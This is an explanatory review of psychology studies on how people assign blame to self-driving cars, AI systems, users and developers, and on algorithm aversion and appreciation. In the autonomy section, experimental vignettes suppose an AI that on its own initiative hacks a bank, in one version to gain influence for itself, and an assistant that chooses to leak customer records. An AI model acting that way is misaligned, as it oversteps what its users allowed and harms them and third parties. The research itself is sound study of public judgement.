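People may also blame a self-driving car for a crash that someone else caused. For example, a human driver might run a red light and hit a self-driving car that is crossing lawfully. Julian De Freitas and colleagues argue that people imagine a human in control of the self-driving car, conclude that this person would have braked or swerved in time, and then hold the car or its maker partly responsible.

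This account draws on a general habit of "what if" thinking. Zhang and colleagues explain in the 2026 paper that people react more strongly to a bad event when something unusual comes before it, because they can easily imagine the usual course of events. If a commuter dies on the one day she takes a different road home, her family will keep thinking about the road she normally took. An empty driver's seat is unusual in the same way to people who are used to human drivers.

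The comparison may be unfair, because people probably imagine an alert and skilful driver, while a real one might have been looking at a phone. If the struck car has a human driver, people have less reason to imagine someone else in the seat.

The imagined-driver account conflicts with the Cardiff explanation. Zhang and colleagues think people blame a machine in a sudden emergency because they believe it should react faster than a human. De Freitas and colleagues think people blame it because they believe a human would have done better. One person can't consistently hold both beliefs about the same crash, but different people may hold different ones.

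The existing evidence doesn't settle the question. Franklin and colleagues found that participants thought machines were somewhat more likely than humans to make a mistake, which fits the idea that people blame the machine more because they imagine a better human driver. The bus scenario fits the Cardiff explanation better. If people thought a human driver would have seen the danger coming, imagining one should have made them blame the machine more, but they blamed it less. A clearer test would be to tell participants that even an excellent human driver could not have avoided the crash. If the extra blame came from imagining a better driver, it should then disappear.

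### Do higher expectations justify the extra blame?

Nguyen and colleagues describe a model by the psychologist Bertram Malle in which blame for unintended harm depends on whether someone had a duty to prevent it and could have done so. People blame a lifeguard who fails to save a swimmer more than a bystander who can't swim, and few would call that a bias. If a self-driving car can see in every direction and react faster than any person, it is reasonable to blame it more than a human driver for hitting a child the human could not have avoided. By the same reasoning, the human deserves more blame in the bus scenario if humans are better at predicting what the passengers will do.

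This defence works only if people believe that the machine is more capable. Franklin and colleagues' participants expected more mistakes from machines than from humans, so the team rejected superior competence as an explanation. That conclusion may be too strong. Participants answered the question after reading five stories in which the driver crashed, so those who read about a self-driving car might well have expected it to crash again.

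"Expect" can mean predict or demand. A mother may predict that her teenage son will come home late and still be angry when he does. Similarly, people may think that machines drive worse than humans and still insist that they drive better before allowing them on the road. Franklin and colleagues regard this higher standard as a possible explanation that their data can neither confirm nor rule out. Such a standard would be a good reason to criticise whoever released the car too early, but a weaker reason to blame the car for a crash it could not have prevented.

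Most of these stories don't specify whether either driver could have avoided the accident. When the tree falls, a computer might have enough time to stop safely, or neither driver might. Two drivers with equally good safety records may also differ in how well they can handle a particular emergency. Participants have to fill in such details from their own beliefs, so the experiments can show that people blame a machine more, but not that they are wrong to do so.

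### Stories about unfamiliar cars

Hidalgo and colleagues defend the use of written cases partly because most people will encounter robots through stories in the news and on social media. But real coverage often includes video, a named victim and a statement from the company, and it may continue for weeks. Franklin and colleagues expect media coverage to magnify the small differences they found, because journalists may share the public's bias and people tend to adopt their neighbours' opinions. This is plausible but untested, and detailed coverage could also reduce the blame by showing that another driver ran a red light.

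Most of the participants were also judging a technology they had never used. Liu and Du, Franklin and colleagues, and Hidalgo and colleagues all published their results by 2021, before driverless taxis were common in several American cities. Even in the Cardiff experiments published in 2026, participants who judged the self-driving car had to imagine that such cars would arrive on British roads within a year.

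Blame may change as driverless cars become familiar, but how it changes depends on which explanation is right. If people blame a machine because they think it should react faster than a human, they may blame it even more as they learn how capable it is. The extra blame should instead fade once empty driver's seats are common if people blame the machine because the missing driver stands out.

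## Autonomy: how blame moves between machine, user and maker

The crashes described so far mostly had one driver, either a human or a machine. Many other harms involve at least an AI system, the person using it and the company that built it. People divide the blame among them largely according to how autonomous the system seems, meaning how far it appears to act on its own decisions. They blame a system that seems to choose what to do more than one that merely follows instructions, which they treat a little like a tool.

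### An AI hacks a bank

María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado tested the effect of autonomy in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. About 160 people in Britain and the United States read that a widely used AI system had hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank, costing the bank and its customers millions of dollars. Each person read one of three explanations:

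- A user named Henry Brown told the AI to make money quickly by infiltrating the bank's accounts.
- Brown asked the AI only to "generate money quickly", and it decided that hacking the bank was the best way.
- Brown told the AI that he hoped to fund a political campaign. The AI concluded that money would increase its own influence, and it hacked the bank on its own initiative.

The hack that Brown ordered is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to do damage. The other two versions describe misalignment, in which a system pursues aims or uses means that its makers and users did not intend. Participants rated the AI and Brown separately from 0 to 100, so they could blame both heavily.

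| What happened | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user | AI as a cause | User as a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 47 | 87 | 62 | 82 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses the hack | 74 | 50 | 80 | 51 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 73 | 49 | 78 | 48 |

Participants blamed Brown 37 points less when he didn't ask for a crime, which is unsurprising. The blame ratings for the AI are better evidence about autonomy, because the AI carries out the same hack in every version. Participants blamed it 27 points more when it chose the hack than when it was obeying an order (d = 0.86).

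People did not blame the AI any more when it had also chosen the goal. Once it had decided to rob a bank, they seemed not to care whether it wanted the money for Brown or for itself. At least for such an obvious crime, blame may therefore depend on whether an AI acts autonomously rather than on how much autonomy it has.

Brown still got 49 points, which is odd because he had only talked about his ambitions. Some participants may have doubted the account he gives in court, and others may have left the slider near the middle because they were unsure. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people hold a human responsible if they see even a little human control over the system.

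People also judge the ordered hack differently from cases where both parties are human. In an earlier experiment by Cheung and colleagues, one person instigated a harmful act and another carried it out, and participants generally saw the second person as the cause. When an AI carried out the act, participants saw the instigator as the main cause. Carro and Lagnado's explanation is that a human accomplice can refuse, while an AI system seems to have little choice. If so, people may become less forgiving of obedient AI systems as they learn that developers train many of them to refuse such requests.

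### The same crime with the roles reversed

These results could still hide a bias against machines, since the AI always did the hacking. Carro and Lagnado ran another study, with 160 people, in which the AI gave the instructions and Brown hacked the bank. The AI told him to hack it in one version and only to make money quickly in the other, where he chose the crime himself. The table compares blame for a human and an AI that played the same part.

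| Part played | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hack | 87 | 57 |
| Carries out an ordered hack | 87 | 47 |
| Asks only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chooses to hack and does so | 94 | 74 |

The human got more blame in every row. A general bias against machines would have produced the opposite pattern, particularly in the last row, where the human and the AI made the same decision and committed the same crime. The result fits the harm-and-intention model, in which a very harmful act counts more against a person if it looks fully deliberate.

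The gap in blame between a person and an AI was widest, at 40 points, when the agent carried out an order. It halved to 20 points when the agent chose the crime. A gap may remain because people see even an AI that makes its own decisions as less free than a person, or because they think blame doesn't quite make sense for a machine, however free it is.

Brown got as much blame for obeying the AI as for giving it orders. Orders from a human superior are often a partial excuse. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which people held the mechanics less accountable than the executives who had pressured them. But an AI system can't sack Brown, and he could have closed the window.

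The comparison is imperfect because Carro and Lagnado did not randomly assign people to the two groups. They recruited the people who rated Brown as the hacker separately, and those people were about seven years older on average. Differences between the groups probably don't explain gaps of 20 to 40 points, but they make the exact size of the gaps uncertain. The gap in the last row may also be too small, because an average of 94 leaves participants little room to blame the human more.

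### Adding the company that built the AI

Another 159 people read versions of the story with a negligent developer. In the version where Brown ordered the hack, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the version where the AI chose the hack, the developer had skipped tests that might have revealed the problem.

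| Version | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack, no developer mentioned | 47 | 87 | – |
| User orders the hack, negligent developer | 49 | 88 | 78 |
| AI chooses the hack, no developer mentioned | 74 | 50 | – |
| AI chooses the hack, negligent developer | 68 | 36 | 82 |

The developer's negligence did not reduce Brown's blame when he had ordered the crime. When he had asked only for money, his blame fell by 13 points, and the developer got more blame than even the AI. In this version, Brown also left the AI unattended while he went grocery shopping, which should have made him look worse.

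Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding another human to a story changes how people judge the humans in it but not how they judge the AI. Their data support this only weakly. Brown's blame fell by 13 points, a change that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). The AI's blame also fell, by five points, and there was no reliable difference between the two falls.

Another of their studies casts doubt on the conclusion for a different reason. It had no developer and described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose the hack, participants gave the language model 70 points of blame, the tool 79 and Brown only 28. Describing the AI as two components lowered Brown's blame by 22 points, more than adding a human developer did. Perhaps having anything else to blame makes a user who meant no harm seem less important.

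Philosophers worry that an AI system could act so independently that nobody could fairly answer for what it did, a problem they call the responsibility gap. Carro and Lagnado think their results run counter to this idea, because participants readily blamed the developer even when the AI chose the crime. But the developer in the story was careless, and so could fairly be held responsible. The difficult case is a company that tested its system thoroughly and still could not have foreseen the hack. People might well blame that company too, but that would not show that it deserved the blame.

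### When a human and a machine both make a mistake

In the bank story, Brown and the AI are at fault for very different things. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) made the faults more equal by describing cars with a main driver and a backup driver who could intervene. Either could be a human or a machine. In a Tesla on Autopilot, for example, the machine drives and the human supervises, while Toyota's Guardian system supervises a human driver.

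In one type of crash, the main driver is about to pass a pedestrian safely when the backup driver swerves and kills the pedestrian. Participants blamed whichever driver had made the mistake. In the first study of the published version (Awad and Levine, 2020), making the mistake added 64 points to a driver's rating on a 100-point scale that combined blame and causal responsibility. Being human rather than a machine added only 2 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

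When the main driver heads straight for the pedestrian and the backup driver fails to step in, both have made a mistake. In each of the first two studies, the human got about 17 points more blame than the machine in these cases. The machine's rating as main driver also depended on its backup. It averaged 68 when the backup was another machine and 57 when the backup was a human, although it drove in exactly the same way. With no backup driver, it averaged 76.

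Awad and colleagues checked whether people blamed the machine less because they expected less of it. Participants rated human and machine drivers as equally competent, so low expectations probably weren't the reason. Some of the machine's blame ratings were for the company that made the car, so participants weren't just refusing to blame an object.

People blamed the human more than the machine in all five published studies, but the size of the gap varied a great deal. When the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, the human got only about 4 points more blame. In the largest study, with 2,000 participants, the gap was less than 3 points, which would rarely matter in practice.

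Awad and Levine compare their results with the reaction to the first death in a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of a lorry against a bright sky. Much of the press coverage focused on the driver, and a rumour spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film. Investigators later found no evidence for it.

These results are hard to reconcile with those for the trip to the grocery shop. A human who failed to supervise a car got more blame than the machine, but a human who failed to supervise a bank-robbing AI got about half as much blame as the machine. One likely reason is that the AI chose to commit a crime, while the car failed to stop. People also know that a backup driver must watch the road, but few would expect to watch a general-purpose assistant work.

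*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) examines cases in which a human and a machine act independently and either may break a rule. Its three studies, with 628 participants, covered driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed rule-breakers more than rule-followers, and the difference was about the same for humans and machines. The more they blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, whichever was human.

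That is the clearest evidence that people can hold a machine to the same standard as a person if they think it acts independently. It doesn't prove that they always do, because a study can miss a modest difference. The result also conflicts with the 20-point gap between a human and an AI that both chose to hack a bank, perhaps because stealing millions suggests a worse motive than breaking a rule at work.

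### Working alongside an AI

Employees increasingly make decisions with an AI system, and it may be impossible to tell afterwards which of them caused a mistake. In four experiments with 1,801 participants, Nyilasy and colleagues described a two-member team at a bank that had, for example, discriminated against loan applicants, without indicating which member was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where 50 meant equal shares.

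When participants read about an employee called Jo, they gave Jo 64 points if the other team member was an AI and 55 if it was a human colleague. When they imagined doing the job themselves, they took 56 points with an AI and 45 with a colleague. People gave themselves fewer points than they gave Jo, but in both cases they gave the human more when the partner was an AI. The same happened with a filing error that only made another team work overtime.

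Even with this effect, people do not always put most of the responsibility on the human. In the first experiment, participants with an AI partner took 48 points of the responsibility themselves, compared with 41 when they had a human colleague, but they still assigned slightly more than half to the AI.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to autonomy, because participants thought the human was freer to act than the AI. In their second experiment, this perception statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 extra points of responsibility assigned to the human. The evidence that it caused the difference is weaker, because participants assigned responsibility before they rated autonomy and used similar sliders for both. Some may have chosen autonomy ratings to fit their earlier judgement.

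The team expects the effect to reverse if an AI has broad authority and its human partner must follow a fixed procedure. The bank-hacking results suggest the same. But many employers will probably keep describing their AI systems as assistants, and their staff may then be blamed for errors in software they could not inspect or overrule.

### Why a biased algorithm causes less outrage

In the hiring experiment, the human and the algorithm both gave women lower ratings, but people were less outraged at the algorithm. Bigman and colleagues found that this was mainly because participants saw it as less prejudiced. They rated the human's prejudice at 75 out of 100 and the algorithm's at 59. Once the analysis accounted for this difference, the gap in outrage was no longer significant.

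In a separate experiment, participants also thought the algorithm was more objective than the human (51 against 25) and had discriminated less (80 against 89). The judgement about prejudice makes some sense, because an algorithm may have learned its bias by copying past decisions, while a specialist who keeps marking women down may dislike them. The view that the algorithm discriminated less is harder to defend, since both had treated women the same way. Bigman and colleagues recognised that people might have been more outraged by the algorithm because it can reject far more applicants than one person can.

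Participants were also less likely to hold the company legally liable for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by an employee, and they gave it less credit when an algorithm reduced gender inequality. However, they were more outraged if the algorithm came from male programmers at a company known for sexist practices. People seem to look for a person behind the software who could have had a bad motive.

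In three studies with 1,153 participants, Lima and colleagues found that when an AI system gave a plainly discriminatory reason for a decision, such as a person's race or gender, participants blamed its developer and user more, but their blame of the AI did not increase. Blame for developers depended mostly on how unfair the decision seemed, and blame for users on how harmful it seemed.

Neither made much difference to blame for the AI, which depended instead on whether a participant thought machines could deserve blame at all. Participants who thought so blamed the AI about as much as they blamed the people involved, and the rest chose not to blame it. An average blame rating of 50 out of 100 for a machine may therefore be close to hardly anyone's actual rating, because it can come from one group near the top of the scale and another near the bottom.

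### What makes a machine seem blameworthy

Neuroscience News' *When robots commit wrongdoing, people may incorrectly assign the blame* lists several qualities that may lead people to hold a robot responsible: acting without human input, looking human, being aware of its situation, and acting freely and with intention. Psychologists who study how people perceive minds usually distinguish agency, the ability to plan and control one's actions, from experience, the ability to feel. People readily see some agency in robots but very little experience.

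In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) tested whether a label alone could make a machine seem more blameworthy. In one of their 24 accident stories, a metal rod pierces the shoulder of a worker repairing a conveyor belt at a car factory. Either "an autonomous fabrication robot" or "a fabrication machine" was moving the rod, and everything else was the same. On a seven-point scale, the 145 participants rated the robots about 0.3 points higher than the machines for both agency and blame.

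A second study found much the same. Its participants also thought that neither robots nor machines could feel anything, so they could blame a robot more without believing it could suffer or feel guilty. But the label "autonomous" does give readers some relevant information about what caused the accident, because it means that nobody was operating the robot.

Dawtry and Callan also asked 282 people about a military robot that opens fire during a raid in unclear circumstances and kills a girl. Half read about a robot with advanced sensors and little human oversight, and half about a simpler one. Blame for the robot averaged 3.5 out of 7 when it was advanced and 3.0 when it was simple. Blame for the commanding officer averaged 5.0 in both cases, and blame for the operator hardly changed.

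Participants therefore blamed the advanced robot more without blaming the humans less. They also blamed the factory managers equally whether the accident involved a robot or a machine. A company that calls its product autonomous may increase the blame placed on the product without reducing the blame placed on itself.

Nyilasy and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that perceived mind did not explain why people held an AI's human partner more responsible. The two findings may be compatible, because Nyilasy and colleagues' questions about mind combined planning and memory with moral understanding and empathy, while Dawtry and Callan measured agency separately. The bank employees' AI might also have seemed able to make plans but not free to act on them. In that case, people would excuse it because of its limited role in the team, whatever they thought of its mind.

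### Which way the blame will go

Most of the blame tends to go to whoever seems to have freely chosen the harmful act. Suppose a company's customer records are sent to a competitor. If an employee told an AI assistant to send them, people will mostly blame the employee. If the employee asked only for help winning a contract and the assistant chose to leak the records, people will mostly blame the assistant. If the assistant only suggested winning the contract and the employee leaked the records, the employee will get nearly all the blame.

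The most important exception is a careless developer. A developer who skipped the assistant's safety tests may get more blame than the assistant, even though the assistant made the choice. An employee who meant no harm will probably get less blame than before, but one who ordered the leak will not.

The rule also works poorly for accidents, because nobody chooses them. When a machine was the only driver, people often blame it more than they would blame a human for the same crash. When a human and a machine shared the driving and both made a mistake, people tend to blame the human more. If only one made a mistake, people blame that one.

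Discrimination is another kind of exception. An algorithm may reject women without being told to, but people are usually less outraged than when a human does it, because they don't think the algorithm dislikes women. Outrage should rise if they do see prejudice in the algorithm, as participants did in the studies by Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson.

Finally, some people don't think a machine can deserve blame, however independently it acts. Even if they are told that the assistant chose to leak the records, they will probably look for a person or a company to blame.

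## Mistakes: why confidence in machines falls faster

People can respond to a machine's mistake by blaming the machine or by no longer using it. In some experiments, they give up on a machine sooner than on a person who makes larger mistakes. This preference for human judgement is called algorithm aversion, and it may also lead people to demand more safety from self-driving cars. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* credits Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey with coining the phrase in 2015.

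In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies, on subjects such as academic performance and parole violations, and showed that algorithms did better than human judges. A later review of 136 studies found that algorithms had an average advantage of 10%. Many professionals continued to trust their own judgement, and for decades most explanations for this rested on anecdotes.

### Betting on a model that makes mistakes

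Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In their first experiment, 361 participants played the role of a business school admissions officer. They saw information about real applicants, such as test scores, work experience and interview quality. They then predicted the percentile at which each applicant had ranked among classmates on a mixture of grades, fellow students' respect and later career success. A statistical model built from the records of hundreds of earlier students made the same predictions from the same information.

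The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups for a practice stage:

- One group made 15 forecasts and saw how each compared with the true result.
- Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the true results.
- A third made forecasts and saw the model's as well, so they could compare the two.
- The last group skipped this stage and saw no forecasts.

Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more applicants, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the applicant's actual percentile. The choice applied to all ten, so nobody could use the model only for the difficult cases.

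The model's forecasts were off by about 23 percentiles on average, compared with about 27 for the participants'. Betting on the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for betting on themselves. But participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't, even if they had just seen it outperform them. Seeing their own larger mistakes did not make people significantly less willing to bet on themselves.

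Dietvorst and colleagues found the same with a different task, ranking American states by their number of departing airline passengers. Participants' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, yet seeing the model's forecasts still made people less willing to bet on it. This also happened in another experiment where the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so pride in one's own work can't be the whole explanation. Pride may be part of it, because people were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves.

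The table shows average confidence on a five-point scale for people who had seen no forecasts and for people who had seen only the forecasts in question.

| Experiment | Model, not seen | Model, seen | Human, not seen | Human, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, own forecasts | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
| Airlines, first version | 3.40 | 3.34 | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| Airlines, larger repeat | 3.75 | 3.34 | 2.92 | 2.78 |
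| Students, a stranger's forecasts | 3.30 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 2.79 |

Confidence in the model fell further than confidence in the human every time, though only slightly in the first airline experiment. But confidence in the model also started higher, so it could fall faster without ending up lower. In the larger airline experiment, people who had watched both still rated their confidence in the model at 3.36 and in themselves at 2.90.

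Many people nonetheless bet on the human, apparently because they favored the human when they were equally confident in both. Most participants in that position chose the human, and most chose the model only if they trusted it more. Seeing the model make mistakes reduced that extra trust.

Turning away from the model was reasonable for some participants. Someone who expected precise forecasts and then saw the model miss by 23 percentiles had correctly learned that it was less accurate than they expected. Participants were clearly mistaken if they saw both sets of forecasts, saw the human do worse, and still bet on the human.

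### Do people expect machines to be flawless?

Dietvorst and colleagues found little support for an older explanation of algorithm aversion, which is that people want perfection and think a human expert might achieve it, while a formula will certainly make some errors. In the larger airline experiment, every group thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Even among the people who held this view most clearly, 63% bet on the model if they had not seen it perform, and only 55% did if they had.

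High expectations could still reduce confidence in the model by setting people up for disappointment. Participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and themselves 17. The true figures were about 6 and 2. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts expected it to get only 15 exactly right, and those who had seen their own forecasts expected to get about 8. Both estimates were about half as high as those of people who had seen no forecasts, so on this measure people lowered their expectations by about the same proportion for the machine as for themselves. The estimate for the model fell by more answers because it started higher.

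The confidence ratings are better evidence of a double standard. In the same experiment, confidence in the model fell by a statistically significant amount, while people's confidence in themselves did not.

### The belief that machines don't learn

People may also think that a machine will repeat its mistakes. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, participants rated the model better at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious errors, but thought humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. A traveller who picks a slow road to the airport expects to choose better next time, but may see a navigation app's wrong turn as a permanent defect.

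That view was accurate for the statistical model in these experiments, which was a fixed formula. It is less accurate for a system that its developers retrain, and it may overestimate people, who often never find out how their decisions turned out.

Two later findings suggest that this belief affects what people do. In five experiments with 1,167 participants, *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) found that people used an algorithm more in financial and healthcare tasks if it had a "learning" label. Berger and colleagues found that after bad advice, people cut their reliance on an algorithm more than their reliance on a human, unless the algorithm could learn.

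### When one failure counts against every machine

An algorithm's mistake may damage the reputation of algorithms in general, while a human clerk's mistake usually damages only that clerk's reputation. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) tested this in 13 experiments, most of them about government services, with 3,724 participants.

In one experiment, people read a news story based on a real case in Arkansas. A disabled woman's home care had dropped from 56 to 32 hours a week after an algorithm recalculated her needs. Half the participants read instead that a person had done the calculation. Everyone then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, working for the state of Kentucky was to make wrong calculations too. The average rating was 5.3 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.8 for the person (d = 0.36).

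Ignorance of technology doesn't seem to explain the gap. People who worked or had trained in computing showed a gap of about the same size in a similar experiment, and scores on a 16-question test about AI made no difference in another. Longoni and colleagues argue instead that people see algorithms as all alike. On a seven-point similarity scale, participants rated algorithms 5.6 and people doing the same job 4.5.

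To test this explanation, the team told some participants that different states use different contractors, whose algorithms have very little in common. The second algorithm's expected likelihood of failure fell from 5.3 to 4.6, which was not statistically different from the rating for a person. If participants had simply disliked algorithms or held them to a higher standard, this information should not have closed the gap.

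Longoni and colleagues call the effect an overgeneralisation because government agencies build their systems separately or buy them from various companies, but most participants had no way of knowing that. Two states might well use the same software, in which case one defect would affect both, as it would a whole fleet of driverless cars. A clerk's mistake isn't shared with a clerk in another state in this way. The human version was also rather odd, since few readers would expect one person to calculate benefits for an entire state.

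Whether or not the inference is fair, it could harm people. In one experiment, parents and expectant parents read that either an algorithm or a person in Michigan had miscalculated most payments to poor families. They then rated how unlikely they would be to apply for the same help in their own state if they needed it. The average was 4.0 out of 7 when an algorithm would handle their case and 2.9 when a person would. A software failure in one state might therefore discourage families in another from claiming money they are legally entitled to.

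People may also generalise from one task to another. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study whose participants assumed that AI struggles with the same problems as humans, so they concluded too much from its failures at tasks that people find easy. An adult who can't count the letters in a short word probably can't check a contract either, but a chatbot that miscounts the letters might still check the contract well. The same assumption leads people to trust AI too much after it solves a problem that humans find hard.

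### People who prefer the algorithm

Other experiments have found the opposite preference, which Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, named in reply to algorithm aversion. Participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a second estimate. Everyone received the same advice, and only its label changed. The researchers measured how far people moved towards it:

weight on advice = (second estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

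In one task, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice that he weighed 163 pounds, and could then revise their guess. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved an average of 45% of the way toward it, like someone changing a guess from 143 pounds to 152. Those who thought it came from other people moved an average of 30%.

The result was similar for more personal matters. When participants predicted how popular songs would be, they gave advice a weight of 37% if it came from an algorithm and 21% if it came from people. When they predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive, the figures were 38% and 26%. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment, who on average expected participants to prefer the human advice. By then, other researchers were citing the 2015 experiments as proof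 of a general distrust of algorithms, which those experiments had not shown.

Logg and colleagues then reused the airline task from 2015. Before seeing any forecasts, 88% of participants preferred to base their pay on the model's estimate rather than another person's, and 66% preferred it to their own. This fits the 2015 results, in which participants who had seen no forecasts also had more confidence in the model than in the human. Much of the apparent conflict disappears if people start with a good opinion of algorithms and lower it when they see mistakes.

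The order of events doesn't explain everything, though. Logg and colleagues mention a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it err. They also tested 70 American national security professionals, who gave little weight to advice from any source. The professionals made less accurate forecasts than ordinary online participants when both groups had an algorithm's advice. An expert who ignores an algorithm may therefore be averse to advice in general rather than to machines in particular.

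Even people who prefer an algorithm often use it too little. In another experiment, participants learned that an algorithm's advice combined the estimates of 314 people. Their best strategy was to adopt the advice completely, since one more guess adds almost nothing to 314, but on average they moved their own estimates only about a third of the way toward it.

### What the pooled studies find

Because results are mixed, several teams have used meta-analysis, which combines many studies statistically. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example that meets both conditions. Therapy does not meet the second, because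 patients want someone who understands their particular circumstances.

People slightly preferred AI for tasks that met both conditions (d = 0.27) and preferred humans by a wider margin for all other tasks (d = −0.50). The next table breaks this result down, using Qin and colleagues' analysis without eight outliers. Positive numbers mean a preference for AI. The last column gives the range that should contain the true effect in 80% of similar studies.

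| AI seen as more capable? | Personal treatment seen as necessary? | Average effect (d) | Expected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

People prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task is impersonal. For personal matters, they prefer a human even if they think AI is more capable. If they think AI is less capable, the need for personal treatment makes little further difference to their preference. The ranges are wide, so even a study of an impersonal task at which AI seems to excel could find a mild preference for humans.

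*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). If answers roughly follow a bell curve, a random person responding to a human will be more favourable than a random person responding to AI about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no aversion.

The aversion has also shrunk over time, to close to zero in the most recent years, particularly for judgements of competence. It was smaller in more realistic experiments, which suggests some of it comes from asking people to imagine unfamiliar machines. But responses were more negative in transport and public safety than in business, so the small average may understate people's reluctance where a mistake could kill someone.

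The two meta-analyses disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found that people appreciated physical robots more than intangible algorithms, while Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to robots. The teams selected different experiments and counted different responses, so we can't safely use either result to predict how people will receive a new robot.

*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) analysed 287 effect sizes covering more than 119,000 people and also found a small, decreasing reluctance to accept AI. All three teams searched overlapping literatures and probably counted many of the same experiments, so this third result is weaker confirmation than it seems.

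None of these averages isolates what happens after a machine makes a mistake. Qin and colleagues, for example, included both the 2015 experiments, in which many participants saw errors, and those of Logg's team, in which none did. The average could shrink because people like AI more at the outset than they used to, even if they still abandon it just as quickly after an error.

The pooled evidence is also dated. The articles in Qin's analysis appeared between 2000 and 2022, so nearly all participants were judging systems much weaker than today's. A newer paper, *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), repeats some of this research with AI models as participants. All eight models gave human experts higher trust ratings than algorithms, by an average of 5 to 31 points depending on the model. This preference may come from the human writing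 they were trained on, but their answers are not evidence of how people react when a current AI agent makes a mistake.

### Giving up a tool is different from blaming it

Algorithm aversion is different from the blame that people assign after a crash. People can stop relying on a tool without holding it responsible for harm, as when a cook throws away an unreliable thermometer after a ruined dinner. The participants who abandoned the admissions model had lost a few dollars at most, and nobody asked them whether the model had done wrong.

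People can blame an algorithm less than a person and still be less willing to rely on it. Longoni and colleagues describe research by Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi in which people forgave a brand more readily when an algorithm rather than a person had caused the harm. Outrage at biased hiring software is similarly muted. A job applicant might be less angry at a biased algorithm than at a biased manager and still prefer to have a human read the application.

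A person can refuse to use AI and still accept society running the risk. A patient may insist on a human doctor but not object if a neighbour chooses an AI one. Another person may use a chatbot every day and still want strict limits on the companies that build it. An average aversion of −0.21 can't be converted into a number of acceptable deaths, and it measures something different from the demand that driverless cars be several times safer than human drivers.

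The government experiments come closest to testing imposed risk, because people can choose whether to apply for benefits but not who calculates them. But participants judged how likely a mistake was and whether they would apply, not whether the government should be allowed to use the software.

### Getting people to keep using a good algorithm

The best-known remedy is to let people change the algorithm's answer a little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) asked participants to predict students' percentiles on a mathematics test and offered them a model that was off by an average of 17.5 percentiles. Only 32% chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

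In a larger experiment with 816 people, the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered:

| Largest permitted change | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

People who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 2 percentiles changed them by only 1.3 on average. Even the full 2 would make almost no difference to a forecast that is typically wrong by 17.5 percentiles. They seemed to want some say in the result more than the power to correct it. They also forecast more accurately than people who couldn't adjust the model's forecasts, because more of them used the model.

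Giving people too much freedom to change a model's forecasts can cancel the benefit. In the airline version of this experiment, some participants could change ten of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount. They chose the model as often as people who could make only small adjustments, but they made such large changes that they forecast no better than the group that couldn't make any.

Dietvorst and colleagues also studied people after they had used the model and learned how well it had done. Those who had been able to adjust its forecasts were more tolerant of its errors and more willing to use it again. This is the most relevant result for algorithm aversion, which was first described as people giving up on algorithms after seeing them make mistakes.

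Letting people adjust a machine's output could be harder outside forecasting. A small change to a predicted test score is harmless, but a passenger who nudges the steering of a driverless car could cause a crash. Even a control that does almost nothing might shift blame to the passenger, because people tend to blame the human more than the machine when the two share the driving and both make a mistake. A company could use such a control to attract customers and then cite it after an accident to avoid blame.

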